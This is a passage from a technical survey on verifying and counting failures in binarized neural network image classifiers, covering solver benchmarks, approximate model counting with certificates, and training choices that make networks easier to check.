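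The same holds for a network. A positive bound proves robustness against the wrong class being checked. If the bound is zero or negative, there may be a failing input, or the bound may be too loose. The method does not produce an input that would show which is the case.

Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues found that the basic relaxation can be worse than the linear one. They improved it by adding constraints that are always true, such as (h + 1)(n − s) ≥ 0, which holds because h is at least −1 and s, a sum of n terms of −1 or +1, is at most n. This constraint doesn't restrict the actual network, but in the relaxation it limits the new variable that stands for h · s. They proved that the improved bound is never worse than the linear one. For a random network with 500 inputs and two fully connected hidden layers of 100 neurons, the added constraints raised the bound from about −79 to −27, while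 the linear bound was −78.

The computation uses many small matrices instead of one large one, because neurons interact only with those in neighbouring layers. In a network with two hidden layers, each matrix covers all first-layer neurons and either one input or one second-layer neuron, so the matrices grow with the width of the first layer.

The experiments covered 100 MNIST images and networks with two hidden layers of 500 neurons. For the sparser network, the bound certified 60 images when every pixel could change by half a grey level. An exact integer-programming solver proved 94 robust and was faster. At one and a half levels, the bound certified 6 images and the solver 12, but the bound took 38 seconds on average and the solver took 428. Pixel values in ordinary 8-bit images differ by whole levels, so a change of less than one level matters only for inputs with finer values.

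The bound did better when the limit applied to the Euclidean distance between images. At the largest distance tested, it certified 13 images for this network, while the exact solver proved 6 robust within ten minutes each. An auditor could therefore compute the bound first and then use the exact solver on the images the bound doesn't certify.

### The experiments side by side

In this table, a query counts as "answered" if the solver found a failing input or proved that none exists. The semidefinite bound can only prove that none exists.

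| Study | Inputs and hidden layers | Allowed change | Time limit | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, shared counts | 784; 3 × 100 | Any input, condition on two scores | 90 min | 4 of 4 |
| | 2,352; 3 × 500 | Same | 90 min | 4 of 5 |
| | 2,352; 3 × 1,000 | Same | 90 min | 4 of 4 |
| Narodytska and colleagues, SAT | 784; 200–100–100–100, plain digits | 1, 3 or 5 grey levels per pixel | 300 s | 90%, 94%, 96% |
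| | Same shape, digits on photographs | Same | 300 s | 96%, 54%, 52% |
| Lazarus and Kochenderfer | MNIST, widths not stated | 10% or 30% of the grey range per pixel | 120 s | 100% |
| Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues, exact solver | 784; 500–500, 34% of weights zero | 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 1.5 levels per pixel | 600 s | 98%, 98%, 65%, 32% |
| Same, semidefinite bound | Same | Same | None stated | 91%, 60%, 21%, 6% |
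| Same, exact solver | 784; 500–500, 19% of weights zero | 0.25 or 0.75 levels per pixel | 600 s | 98%, 29% |
| Kim and Luedtke, all inequalities | 784; two to four layers of 100 to 500 | Total change, chosen for each image | 3,600 s | 97% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the queries differ too much in difficulty. Kim and Luedtke chose changes close to the largest they could verify. Lazarus and Kochenderfer used black-and-white inputs, so the allowed change left most pixel values the same.

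A larger allowed change can make a query easier or harder. On plain digits, the SAT solver answered more queries as the allowed change grew, probably because failing inputs became easier to find. On digits with photographs behind them, it answered far fewer as the change grew. It proved 138 of those 200 images robust when the allowed change was one grey level, but only 3 when it was five.

### The verification competition

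Different tools run on the same problems in the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan proposed a set of binarized traffic-sign networks for it (*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, 2023). In their problems, each pixel value may change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15. According to *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023), the organizers said that no tool from the 2022 competition could handle these networks.

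They were still among the problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), and tools can now answer some of the queries. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, one tool found failing inputs for instances 22, 23, 24, 27 and 28 in under four seconds each, and for instance 26 in about four minutes. Instances 20, 21 and 25 have a question mark instead of an answer. Such quick answers show that a tool can find failing inputs, which is often much easier than proving that none exist.

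### Whether time grows with width

According to the theory, some wide networks are intractable to check, but others may still be quick. Measuring the effect of width in trained networks would require varying it while keeping the depth, the allowed change and the sparsity fixed, which none of these studies fully does.

Kim and Luedtke ran the closest test, a side experiment on six small networks with black-and-white inputs. They used the plain big-M method with nine separate problems. The table gives the average time per image in seconds.

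| Neurons per hidden layer | One hidden layer, 1 flip | One hidden layer, 5 flips | Two hidden layers, 1 flip | Two hidden layers, 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 128 | 4.5 | 9.3 | 5.3 | 64.9 |

Solving time grew with width in every column. With two hidden layers and five flips, quadrupling the layers' width made the solver 43 times slower. Adding a second layer had no effect on the time at 32 neurons but increased it sevenfold at 128. This fits the theory that depth makes checking harder unless the first layer is narrow.

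Three widths are too few to tell exponential from polynomial growth. Kim and Luedtke also used only one network of each shape, changed the width of both layers together, and did not report how many weights were zero.

For very small changes, trying every possibility is faster than running the solver. At a million forward passes per second, trying every pair of flips in a 784-pixel image takes about 0.3 seconds, while the solver needed 29 seconds for the largest of these networks. At five flips, trying every combination would take about 28 days, while the solver needed 65 seconds.

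Other comparisons point in the same direction but have their own weaknesses:

- Two pairs of the larger networks by Kim and Luedtke differ only in the first hidden layer, which has 100 or 200 neurons. With the single problem, the average time rose from 29 to 120 seconds for one pair and from 58 to 296 for the other. With all the inequalities, it rose from 7 to 16 and from 11 to 30. The allowed changes were not the same, however, because they were chosen separately for each network.
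- The traffic-sign networks by Cheng and colleagues have the same depth and inputs. Going from 500 to 1,000 neurons per layer roughly doubled the time, from between four and five minutes to between nine and ten. This covers only queries for which a suitable input existed.
- Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues computed semidefinite bounds for random networks with 1,000 inputs and ten connections per neuron. With two layers of 100, 200 and 300 neurons, the times were 13, 244 and 1,203 seconds. That is roughly the fourth power of the width, but it is the cost of computing a bound and not of finding an exact answer.

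Networks of the same width can take very different amounts of time to check. The two trained networks by Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues have the same layer sizes, but 34% of the weights are zero in one and 19% in the other. When each pixel could change by half a grey level, the exact solver took 1.2 seconds on average for the sparser network and 221 seconds for the denser one. The networks may differ in other ways too, so sparsity may not explain the whole gap.

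The number of neurons that an allowed change can affect may predict solving time better than width does. By the rough estimate we used for compiled networks, four input flips can change about 22% of first-layer neurons with 784 inputs, or 7 neurons in a layer of 32 and 28 in a layer of 128. A solver can fix the values of the rest before it starts searching. None of the studies tests this explanation directly.

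### How to read a timeout

A solver settles a query by finding a failing input or, if the translation and the solver are correct, by showing that none exists. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and Soos, 2025) reduces the need to trust the solver by having it write a proof that another program can check.

A timeout does not show whether the network is robust. Even an hour of searching without finding a failing input is not evidence of robustness, because the solver does not sample the allowed images at random and may have covered only a small part of them.

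Reports should therefore count timeouts separately. For the sparser network by Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues, at one and a half grey levels, the exact solver found failing inputs for 20 of the 100 images, proved 12 robust and left 68 open. The share of robust images is therefore between 12% and 80%. Counting the open cases as robust would give 80%. Leaving them out would give 37.5%, which assumes that they are robust at the same rate as the cases the solver could answer.

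Average times can mislead in the same way. For digits with photographs behind them, Narodytska and colleagues report that the SAT solver took 44 seconds on average at three grey levels, but this average covers only the 107 queries it answered. The other 93 timed out at 300 seconds.

When a solver times out, an auditor can often learn more by changing the query than by waiting longer. A network that is robust to changes up to a given size is also robust to smaller ones, so a failure at one limit implies failure at every larger limit. After a timeout at three grey levels, for example, the auditor can try to prove robustness at one level and look for a failing input at five. If both succeed, the auditor can report that the network is robust on that image at one level and not at five, with the levels in between unresolved.

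## Counting failing inputs and proving the count

Trained networks often have at least one failing input, so it is often no surprise when a solver finds one. In the benchmark that Yang and colleagues used for their work on certified reasoning, 835 of 960 robustness queries had at least one failing input. Developers usually claim that a network is right with high probability rather than always, and testing that claim requires knowing how many inputs fail. A decision diagram gives the exact number for a narrow network, but for wider ones an auditor usually has to accept an approximate count.

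### What an approximate count guarantees

Let N be the true number of failing inputs. An approximate counter takes a tolerance ε and an error probability δ, and returns a number c such that

N/(1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε) · N

with probability at least 1 − δ. Common settings are ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. If the counter then returns 1,000, N is between 556 and 1,800, unless this is one of the at most 20% of runs that go wrong. The probability comes from the counter's own random choices, so the guarantee holds for every network, however rare its failures are.

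If N is 0, both limits are 0, so the counter has to return 0. We can therefore use an approximate count to decide, with high probability, whether any failing input exists. Approximate counting is thus at least as hard as that yes-or-no question, and practical counters use a SAT solver for the difficult part.

### Halving the set of solutions

*A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2013) introduced ApproxMC, the first such counter that could handle large CNF formulas. Current counters still work in essentially the same way, as *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026) describes. They add random parity constraints to the formula. Each constraint requires the number of ones in a random subset of the variables to be odd or even, depending on a coin flip. A solution satisfies each constraint with probability 1/2, so each constraint leaves about half of the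 solutions.

The three-clause formula that we turned into a network has ten solutions. Suppose the random subsets are {x1, x3, x4} and {x2, x3}. The two parities divide the solutions into four cells:

| Ones among x1, x3, x4 | Ones among x2, x3 | Solutions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 0000, 1001, 1110 | 3 · 4 = 12 |
| Even | Odd | 0100, 1010, 1101 | 3 · 4 = 12 |
| Odd | Even | 0001, 0110 | 2 · 4 = 8 |
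| Odd | Odd | 0101, 1011 | 2 · 4 = 8 |

The coin flips select one cell, and the counter multiplies the number of solutions in it by the number of cells. The four estimates average 10. Other subsets can divide the solutions less evenly. With {x3} and {x4}, the cells contain 1, 2, 3 and 4 solutions, so the estimate could be 4, 8, 12 or 16.

Larger cells give more reliable estimates. Two different solutions both satisfy a random parity constraint with probability 1/4, just as if they were independent. The variance of the number of remaining solutions is therefore at most its mean. If 50 solutions should remain on average, the standard deviation is at most about 7, or 14%. For ε = 0.8, ApproxMC uses a limit of 73 solutions per cell:

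1. Ask the solver for up to 73 solutions. If there are fewer, the count is exact and the work is done.
2. Otherwise, add random parity constraints until fewer than 73 solutions remain. If m constraints leave s solutions, the estimate is s · 2^m.
3. Repeat step 2 with new constraints until there are nine estimates, and return their median.

In *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (2024), Tan, Yang and colleagues proved that a single estimate misses the tolerance with probability at most 0.36. The median of nine estimates misses it only if at least five of them do, which happens at most about 19% of the time. On a small example with 180 solutions, their counter returned 184.

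The number of constraints grows only with the logarithm of N, so a trillion solutions require about 34. A tighter tolerance takes more computation because it raises the limit per cell, from 73 solutions to about 1,300 for ε = 0.1.

### The first counts for BNNs

Baluta and colleagues were the first to count failing inputs of BNNs with such a guarantee, in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*. Their tool, NPAQ, translates the neurons into clauses and runs ApproxMC on the result. Some translations leave an auxiliary variable free, so that one input corresponds to two solutions of the formula. NPAQ counts only distinct settings of the input bits, so it doesn't count such inputs twice.

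The evaluation of NPAQ used 84 trained networks with one to three hidden layers and up to 51,410 parameters. NPAQ answered 1,025 of 1,056 queries (97.1%) within the limit of 24 hours per query. Of the 31 timeouts, 27 involved the largest type of network, which had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons.

The robustness test used 30 MNIST images reduced to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels. The table gives the average share of changed images that the network misclassified.

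| Hidden layers | Test accuracy | Up to 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.1% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 22.3% |
| 50–20 | 79% | 15.6% | 21.7% | 23.7% | 27.9% |
| 100–50 | 80% | 10.3% | 14.9% | 16.3% | 24.0%, 4 timeouts |
| 200–100–100 | 88% | 13.2% | 16.0%, 1 timeout | 21.2%, 4 timeouts | 38.7%, 17 timeouts |

At two flips, where no runs timed out, the 50–20 network failed most often. At five flips, the most accurate network seems to be the least robust, but its average covers only the 13 images for which NPAQ finished.

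They also tested adversarial training, which adds slightly changed images to the training data to make a network more robust. Of 16 networks trained this way, 11 had more failing inputs within two flips than the original network. But 15 of the 16 differences are smaller than a factor of 1.8, so the guarantee alone does not establish them.

The actual errors were probably much smaller than the guarantee allows. In the fairness queries, networks predicted from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. NPAQ estimated how often changing only the person's gender, race or marital status would raise the prediction, lower it or leave it the same. It counted these three outcomes separately. Their shares should total 100%, and in the 12 reported cases they total between 98.4% and 103.1%. Reducing ε from 0.8 to 0.1 changed three of the counts by at most about 10% and took roughly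 16 times as long.

The direction of the bias differed between networks trained on the same data. In the network with 100 hidden neurons, changing "female" to "male" raised the prediction for 9.1% of inputs and lowered it for 2.1%. In the largest network, it raised the prediction for 5.8% and lowered it for 10.2%.

The third set of queries concerned Trojan attacks that make a network choose a particular class whenever an image contains a trigger pattern. One attack worked on 77.7% of test images with the trigger, but on only 0.19% of the 2^96 possible images with it. Nearly all of those possible images are random noise, so the lower figure is a poor estimate of how often the attack would work on real digits.

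### Solving without clauses

NPAQ's formulas had up to about 6.2 million clauses. Yang and colleagues built a solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, that stores each neuron as one counting constraint instead. For each neuron it tracks the number t of literals already known to be true and the number u of literals still undecided. With cardinality threshold R, it applies these rules:

- If t reaches R, the output is 1. If t + u falls below R, the output is 0.
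- If the output has to be 1 and t + u = R, all undecided literals must be true.
- If the output has to be 0 and t = R − 1, all undecided literals must be false.

Jia and Rinard had used equivalent rules in their solver, MiniSatCS. CryptoMiniSat-BNN records shorter reasons for its conclusions, which rule out more cases later in the search. When the output has to be 0 but more than R literals are true, it records only R of them as the cause of the conflict, while MiniSatCS records all the true ones. CryptoMiniSat-BNN also handles parity constraints directly, by adding them together to eliminate variables, which makes it suitable for approximate counting.

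Both solvers answered all 960 yes-or-no queries in the benchmark. The slowest query took CryptoMiniSat-BNN 75 seconds and MiniSatCS 309 seconds.

### Proofs that another program can check

MiniSatCS cannot prove its answer when it finds no failing input. CryptoMiniSat-BNN writes a proof, a list of clauses that each follow from earlier clauses or constraints and that end in a contradiction. Yang and colleagues give a small example with five conditions:

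- x1 ∨ ¬x2
- ¬x1 ∨ x3
- ¬x4
- An odd number of x1, ¬x2 and ¬x3 are true.
- x4 is 1 exactly when at least two of x1, ¬x2 and x3 are true.

The proof that no input satisfies all five has seven steps:

| New clause | Why it follows |
|---|---|
| ¬x1 ∨ ¬x3 | x4 is 0, so the neuron has at most one true literal |
| x2 ∨ ¬x3 | The same reason |
| ¬x3 | If x3 were 1, x1 would be 0 and x2 would be 1, which violates x1 ∨ ¬x2 |
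| ¬x1 | From ¬x1 ∨ x3 |
| ¬x2 | From x1 ∨ ¬x2 |
| x1 ∨ x2 ∨ x3 | If all three were 0, exactly two literals of the parity constraint would be true |
| Contradiction | The last four clauses cannot all hold |

Standard proof formats for SAT solvers have no steps that derive a clause from a neuron or a parity constraint, so Yang and colleagues added them. The solver writes the proof, a second program adds details that make it quick to check, and a third, cake_xlrup-BNN, checks every step. An error in the first two programs therefore cannot make a false proof pass. The checker has been formally proved correct down to its machine code.

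For each of the nine rounds, a count's certificate lists the number of parity constraints, m, and the solutions that remain. The checker confirms that at least 73 different solutions exist with m − 1 constraints, and that the listed solutions are the only ones with m. The second check requires a proof, so each count needs up to nine proofs. Tan and colleagues also wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem behind the guarantee, which covers any kind of Boolean constraint.

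Yang and colleagues tested the yes-or-no pipeline on the 125 queries without a failing input, with a limit of 500 seconds:

| Solver | How it represents neurons | Solved | Solved and checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL | Clauses | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat | Linear inequalities | 123 | 67 |
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN | Counting constraints | 125 | 124 |

CryptoMiniSat-BNN was 9 times as fast as CaDiCaL and 18 times as fast as RoundingSat, including checking time, on the queries that both solvers in each comparison completed.

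The improvement was larger for counting. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, the earlier clause-based counter finished 663 of the 960 queries, but its checker could confirm only 41, because the counter's certificates are extremely large: they have to list the values of all auxiliary variables. The new counter finished 832, and its checker confirmed 827, or 86% of all queries. The reported 218-fold speedup covers only the queries that both pipelines certified, of which there are at most 41. Without certificates, the new counter finished 868 queries, compared with 816 for the best earlier approximate counter and 424 for the exact counter Ganak.

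Trying every input would have been faster than any of the tools in these results. The 2025 benchmark consists of the robustness queries by Baluta and colleagues, which flip at most five of 100 pixels. The largest queries cover about 75 million images, which would take 75 seconds to check at a million forward passes per second. Checking all 960 queries this way would take less than three hours and give exact counts. The benchmark does not include the fairness and Trojan queries, which have up to 2^66 and 2^96 inputs and are far too large for this method.

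### What a certificate covers

A certificate for a "no" answer proves that the formula has no solution, but a certificate for a count proves only that the counter followed its algorithm correctly with a particular set of random bits. The count may still miss the tolerance, as up to 20% of counts can. If developers could rerun the counter with new random bits and submit only the lowest count, the certificate would still be valid but the guarantee would no longer apply, so the auditor should supply the random bits.

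Certificates have already exposed errors. Yang and colleagues found one in the part of CryptoMiniSat-BNN that updates the neurons' counters. Tan and colleagues found an error in how the older tools handled parity constraints, a slight bias in their random bits, and a missing condition in the published proof of the guarantee.

A certificate covers the formula but not the translation of the network into that formula. Fichte and Szeider (2026), in *count-catcher*, address the same gap for exact counts in mathematics. Their tool turns a certified count into a theorem about a formula, and the user must separately prove that the formula's solutions correspond to the objects of interest. Although an extra variable that appears in no clause would never change a yes-or-no answer, they point out that it doubles the count.

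The deployed software can also differ from the network's mathematical definition. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave differently depending on the order and precision of floating-point operations, and existing verifiers failed to detect this. BNNs mostly avoid this problem, since their hidden layers only count bits.

A certificate also doesn't show whether the auditor counted the right inputs. NPAQ gives every possible image the same weight, so a certified count for the Trojan attack above would still consist mostly of noise. Baluta and colleagues suggest weighted counting as an extension, but the auditor would then have to choose the weights.

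### When random sampling is enough

Random sampling runs the deployed network directly, so it needs no translation and no solver. If a share p of inputs fail, an auditor needs about 5/p samples, enough to expect about five failures, to estimate p to within a factor of 1.8 with 80% confidence.

| Share of inputs that fail | Samples needed | Time at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 50 | Less than a millisecond |
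| 1 in a million | 5 million | 5 seconds |
| 1 in a billion | 5 billion | 83 minutes |
| 1 in 10^12 | 5 trillion | 58 days |

For failure rates like those in the robustness table, about 50 samples per image would give the same guarantee as NPAQ's default settings. Baluta and colleagues justify NPAQ by its ability to handle rare failures, but the average failure rates they report for robustness are all above 10%.

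If the failure rate is 1 in 10^12, a billion random samples have only a 0.1% chance of including a failure. If they include none, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in a billion, which is 3,000 times the true rate. Among the images made by flipping at most ten pixels of a 784-pixel image, this rate still means more than ten billion failures, and an attacker would search for them.

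An approximate counter needs only about 28 parity constraints to count ten billion solutions. However, its guarantee does not bound the running time, and the robustness experiments above did not include inputs of this size.

Other statistical methods can measure rarer failures than plain sampling can. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) uses multilevel splitting, which estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. For example, twelve stages with a probability of 10% each give 1 in 10^12. At each stage, the method keeps the inputs that come closest to failing and generates new ones from them. Baluta and colleagues object that this approach has no provable error bound. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) offers a guarantee and works for any network you can run. But it tests whether the failure rate is above a chosen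 threshold, up to a fixed additive error, and even an error of one in a million is far too large when the rate is 1 in 10^12.

An auditor can therefore start by testing a few thousand random inputs. If none of them fails, a solver can check whether any failing input exists, and an approximate count is worth the effort only if the solver finds one.

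## Choosing width and sparsity when training a network that must be checked

How much computation an audit takes depends largely on choices the designer makes before training, including the width of the first hidden layer, the number of connections per neuron, the cardinality thresholds and the number of input levels. In some experiments, such choices cut the time for a robustness check from more than half an hour to a few milliseconds, usually with some loss of accuracy.

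### What each choice changes

The clause counts in this table are for the sequential counter.

| Choice | Effect on checking | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer width w | A diagram tracks up to (R + 1)^w combinations of counts per input bit | With thresholds of 10, going from 5 to 10 neurons raises this limit from 161,051 to 26 billion |
| Connections per neuron | Each literal lengthens the neuron's constraint | With R at half the connections, going from 561 connections to 29 reduces the clauses from 629,000 to 1,670 |
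| Threshold R | A counter can stop at R | With 784 connections, lowering R from 392 to 3 reduces the clauses from 1.2 million to 8,619 |
| Input levels | Coarser levels leave fewer bits free | If a pixel between 0 and 1 may change by 0.1, 8-bit levels leave about 50 bits free, and a step of 0.61 leaves at most one |

Jia and Rinard point out that small thresholds also help a solver that handles counting constraints directly, because it can set a neuron's output earlier. If the literals are random, the output is hardest to predict when the threshold R is about half the number of literals.

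### Missing connections are not the same as small thresholds

Jia and Rinard use "sparsity" to mean the share of connections that are missing, while Marzouk and colleagues use it to mean a small cardinality threshold.

A neuron with 10 connections never has more than 10 true literals, so any threshold above 10 turns it off permanently. Few connections therefore force a small threshold, but a neuron connected to all 784 pixels can also have a threshold of 3. Such a neuron is easy to encode, but only 307,721 of the 2^784 possible inputs turn it off.

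Neurons can also have many connections even when a high percentage are missing. One network by Jia and Rinard has a layer with 3,136 inputs and 90% of its connections missing, which leaves about 314 per neuron. The average threshold in that network is 115.

Combining a narrow first layer with few connections can discard most of the input. Five neurons with ten connections each are connected to at most 50 of the 784 pixels, so at least 734 pixels cannot affect the network's output.

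### Removing weights during training

In 2020, Narodytska and colleagues trained a BNN with hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons. They set a weight to 0 whenever the real-valued copy used in training was within 0.03 or 0.04 of 0, depending on the dataset.

They also tested an L1 penalty and stabilization. The L1 penalty grows with the absolute size of the copies, which pushes more weights to 0. Stabilization estimates the smallest and largest sum a neuron can have under the allowed input changes, and rewards the network if both have the same sign. The output of such a stable neuron is constant, so the encoding can replace it with a fixed bit. On average, about 40% of the neurons became stable.

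The table gives test accuracy and the number of nonzero weights. Fashion-MNIST consists of small images of clothing.

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Digits on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BNN | 96.5%, 623,000 | 82.1%, 623,000 | 74.3%, 623,000 |
| Zero weights allowed | 96.4%, 32,000 | 84.1%, 37,000 | 78.2%, 41,000 |
| With stabilization | 95.9%, 32,000 | 83.2%, 37,000 | 78.3%, 38,000 |
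| With L1 penalty | 96.0%, 20,000 | 83.7%, 35,000 | 78.4%, 36,000 |
| With both | 95.2%, 20,000 | 82.9%, 37,000 | 80.0%, 34,000 |

Removing about 95% of the weights lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on MNIST and raised it on the other two datasets. The ordinary BNN therefore had many more connections than these tasks required.

They then used a SAT solver to look for failing inputs near each of 100 images per dataset, allowing changes of 1 to 20 grey levels per pixel. For the ordinary BNNs, most attempts exceeded the 10-gigabyte memory limit for generating the formula. For the networks with zero weights, the solver answered at least 95% of the queries within 100 seconds in all but one test. Stabilization made solving three to six times faster, which supports the idea that solving time depends on how many neurons an allowed change can affect.

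The paper reports a speedup of 10 to 20 times over earlier studies, which used smaller networks. It gives no speedup figure for the same architecture because the ordinary version was too hard to solve.

A network that is easier to check can be less robust. On MNIST with changes of up to five grey levels, the solver found failing inputs for 13 of 100 images when the network was trained with the L1 penalty, and for 43 when training also used stabilization. In this case, stabilization also enlarged the average formula from 20,000 clauses to 33,000.

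Fewer weights also made counting easier. An approximate counter with a 600-second limit finished on 71% of the vulnerable MNIST images for the network with some weights set to zero, and on all of them with the L1 penalty.

### Balancing layers and penalizing large thresholds

Setting small weights to 0 tends to leave convolutional layers dense, which makes the network harder to check. In a small MNIST network by Jia and Rinard, each first-layer filter has 16 weights and covers 14 × 14 positions, so one remaining weight can add a literal to 196 constraints.

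The alternative, BinMask, gives each weight a second trainable number that determines whether the connection exists. Training gradually reduces this number and learns the weight's sign separately. On MNIST, the older method removed 81% of all weights but only 16% of those in the first layer, while BinMask removed 84% of all weights and 91% of those in the first layer. With BinMask, the average solving time over 40 images fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds, and test accuracy fell from 97.59% to 97.35%.

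Balanced layers were not enough for a larger network with four convolutional layers and two fully connected hidden layers of 512 neurons. Jia and Rinard therefore added a penalty proportional to how far a threshold exceeds 5. Their ablation study in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks (Supplementary Material)* (2020) measures the two effects separately. All four MNIST networks in this table have the same architecture and non-adversarial training.

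| Training | Connections missing | Average threshold | Largest threshold | Average solving time | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small weights set to 0 | 86% | 115.3 | Not stated | 2,522 s | 99.07% |
| BinMask | 86% | 119.4 | Not stated | 2,595 s | 98.94% |
| Small weights set to 0, with penalty | 87% | 4.3 | 146.3 | 886 s | 95.58% |
| BinMask, with penalty | 89% | 3.8 | 22.3 | 0.664 s | 96.88% |

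The networks have nearly the same share of missing connections, but their solving times differ by a factor of almost 4,000. The real factor is larger, because about 70% of the queries for the two networks without the penalty reached the one-hour limit. A low average threshold is not enough for fast verification either. Jia and Rinard attribute the third network's slow verification to some large thresholds it still had.

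The choice of solver also affects the time. The times in the table are for MiniSatCS. On the last network, RoundingSat took 34 seconds on average, the general-purpose solver Z3 took 147, and MiniSat, which accepts only clauses, took 226. So the penalty reduced the time by a larger factor than the choice of solver did.

The tractability theorem for small width and thresholds does not explain this speed. The first layer has 32 filters at 28 × 28 positions, or 25,088 neurons, and (R + 1)^25,088 is enormous even for R = 1. The short times were measured on these trained networks and do not guarantee that another network with small thresholds will be easy to check.

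### Accuracy when the network must also be robust

With adversarial training, faster checking comes with a larger loss of accuracy. For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 grey levels, the weakest penalty reduced the average solving time from 206 seconds to 0.010 seconds, but test accuracy fell from 53.91% to 40.80%. A penalty 50 times stronger lowered accuracy to 35.17% and the time only to 0.009 seconds. The share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly under every allowed change rose slightly, from 19.28% to 20.08%. A designer should therefore increase the penalty only until checking is fast enough.

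Adversarial training finds changed images with a gradient-based attack, which needs a substitute for the gradient of the sign function. With the usual substitute, the network withstood the attack on 22.79% of the CIFAR-10 test images, but the solver proved it robust on only 11.13%. Jia and Rinard switched to a smoother substitute and retuned it during training to make the attack as strong as possible. They also trained on failing inputs that the solver found. Together, these changes raised the proven share to 22.55%.

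They compared their BNNs with Xiao and colleagues' real-valued networks of the same architecture. For the small architecture, the table gives test accuracy, the share of images proved robust, and the average time per image.

| Dataset and allowed change | BNN | Real-valued network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.44%, 89.29%, 0.016 s | 98.68%, 94.33%, 5.5 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.31%, 66.42%, 0.015 s | 97.33%, 80.68%, 7.1 s |
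| CIFAR-10, 2 grey levels | 46.58%, 26.13%, 0.027 s | 61.12%, 45.93%, 66 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels | 37.75%, 18.93%, 0.033 s | 40.45%, 20.27%, 61 s |

The BNN is hundreds to thousands of times faster to check but scores lower on both accuracy measures in every row. Jia and Rinard call the proven accuracy comparable in most cases. That description is reasonable for the last row but not for CIFAR-10 at 2 grey levels, where the gap is almost 20 points.

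For the large architecture on MNIST with changes of 0.3, the proven shares are 77.59% for the BNN and 59.6% for the real-valued network. But 24.1% of the queries on the real-valued network timed out, so its actual share could be as high as 83.7%.

### Neurons that read only a few bits

A designer can also limit the number of inputs per neuron from the start. *LogicNets* (2020) relies on the fact that a neuron with few input bits is equivalent to a small truth table, whatever its internal arithmetic. According to *PolyLUT* (2023), the table's size grows as 2^(βF) for F inputs of β bits each. Six one-bit inputs need 64 rows, and six two-bit inputs need 4,096.

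*Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) reduced the number of inputs per neuron to two. During training, each neuron is a weighted mixture of the 16 possible two-input logic gates. Afterward, only the gate with the largest weight remains. The resulting networks classify over a million MNIST images per second on one processor core.

Networks of two-input logic gates are easy to translate into clauses. Each of the four rows of a gate's truth table becomes one clause, so a network of 48,000 gates needs at most 192,000 clauses, however wide its layers are. The class scores add more clauses. Each score is usually the number of ones in a group of output gates, so comparing two scores is a counting constraint.

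*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) introduced a SAT encoding for checking global robustness and fairness in logic gate networks. A global property must hold for all inputs, not just those near one image, so the formula has to compare the network's outputs on two inputs that are both free to vary. This is harder to check than most robustness queries for BNNs.

Making these networks wider does not reliably make them more accurate. In *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared small trees of gates that work like convolutional filters. As the number of trees in the first layer grew from 128 to 512, the trees became more alike (their average difference fell from 3.05 to 1.86) and accuracy levelled off. Selecting between groups of gates for each input raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 68.56% to 70.28%. The selection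 uses only logic gates, so the network still has an exact Boolean form. The researchers measured hardware requirements but not verification time.

Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues, in *Truth Table Net*, allow more inputs. Each filter reads at most 16 bits and outputs one, but its internal weights are real numbers. After training, they list all its input patterns and convert the table to clauses. For up to 12 bits, they can find the smallest possible formula. On CIFAR-10, more inputs per filter improved accuracy:

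| Inputs per filter | Rows in the truth table | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 77.5% |
| 8 | 256 | 81.2% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 84.3% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 86.0% |
| 20 | about 1 million | 87.8% |
| 24 | about 17 million | 89.1% |

These networks start with a layer of floating-point weights, which the truth tables don't cover. The networks that Benamira and colleagues verified have no such layer and use filters with nine inputs. The next table compares them with the large BNNs by Jia and Rinard, again by test accuracy, share proved robust and time per image.

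| Dataset and allowed change | Truth-table network | BNN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.33%, 95.12%, 0.012 s | 97.46%, 91.68%, 0.112 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.43%, 66.24%, 0.065 s | 96.36%, 77.59%, 0.118 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2 grey levels | 49.23%, 32.32%, 0.06 s | 47.35%, 30.49%, 0.175 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels | 31.13%, 21.08%, 0.04 s | 35.00%, 22.55%, 0.178 s |

The truth-table networks were faster to check in every case and more robust against small changes, but the BNNs were more robust against large changes. Benamira and colleagues needed only a general-purpose solver, so limiting the inputs per neuron can remove the need for a specialized one.

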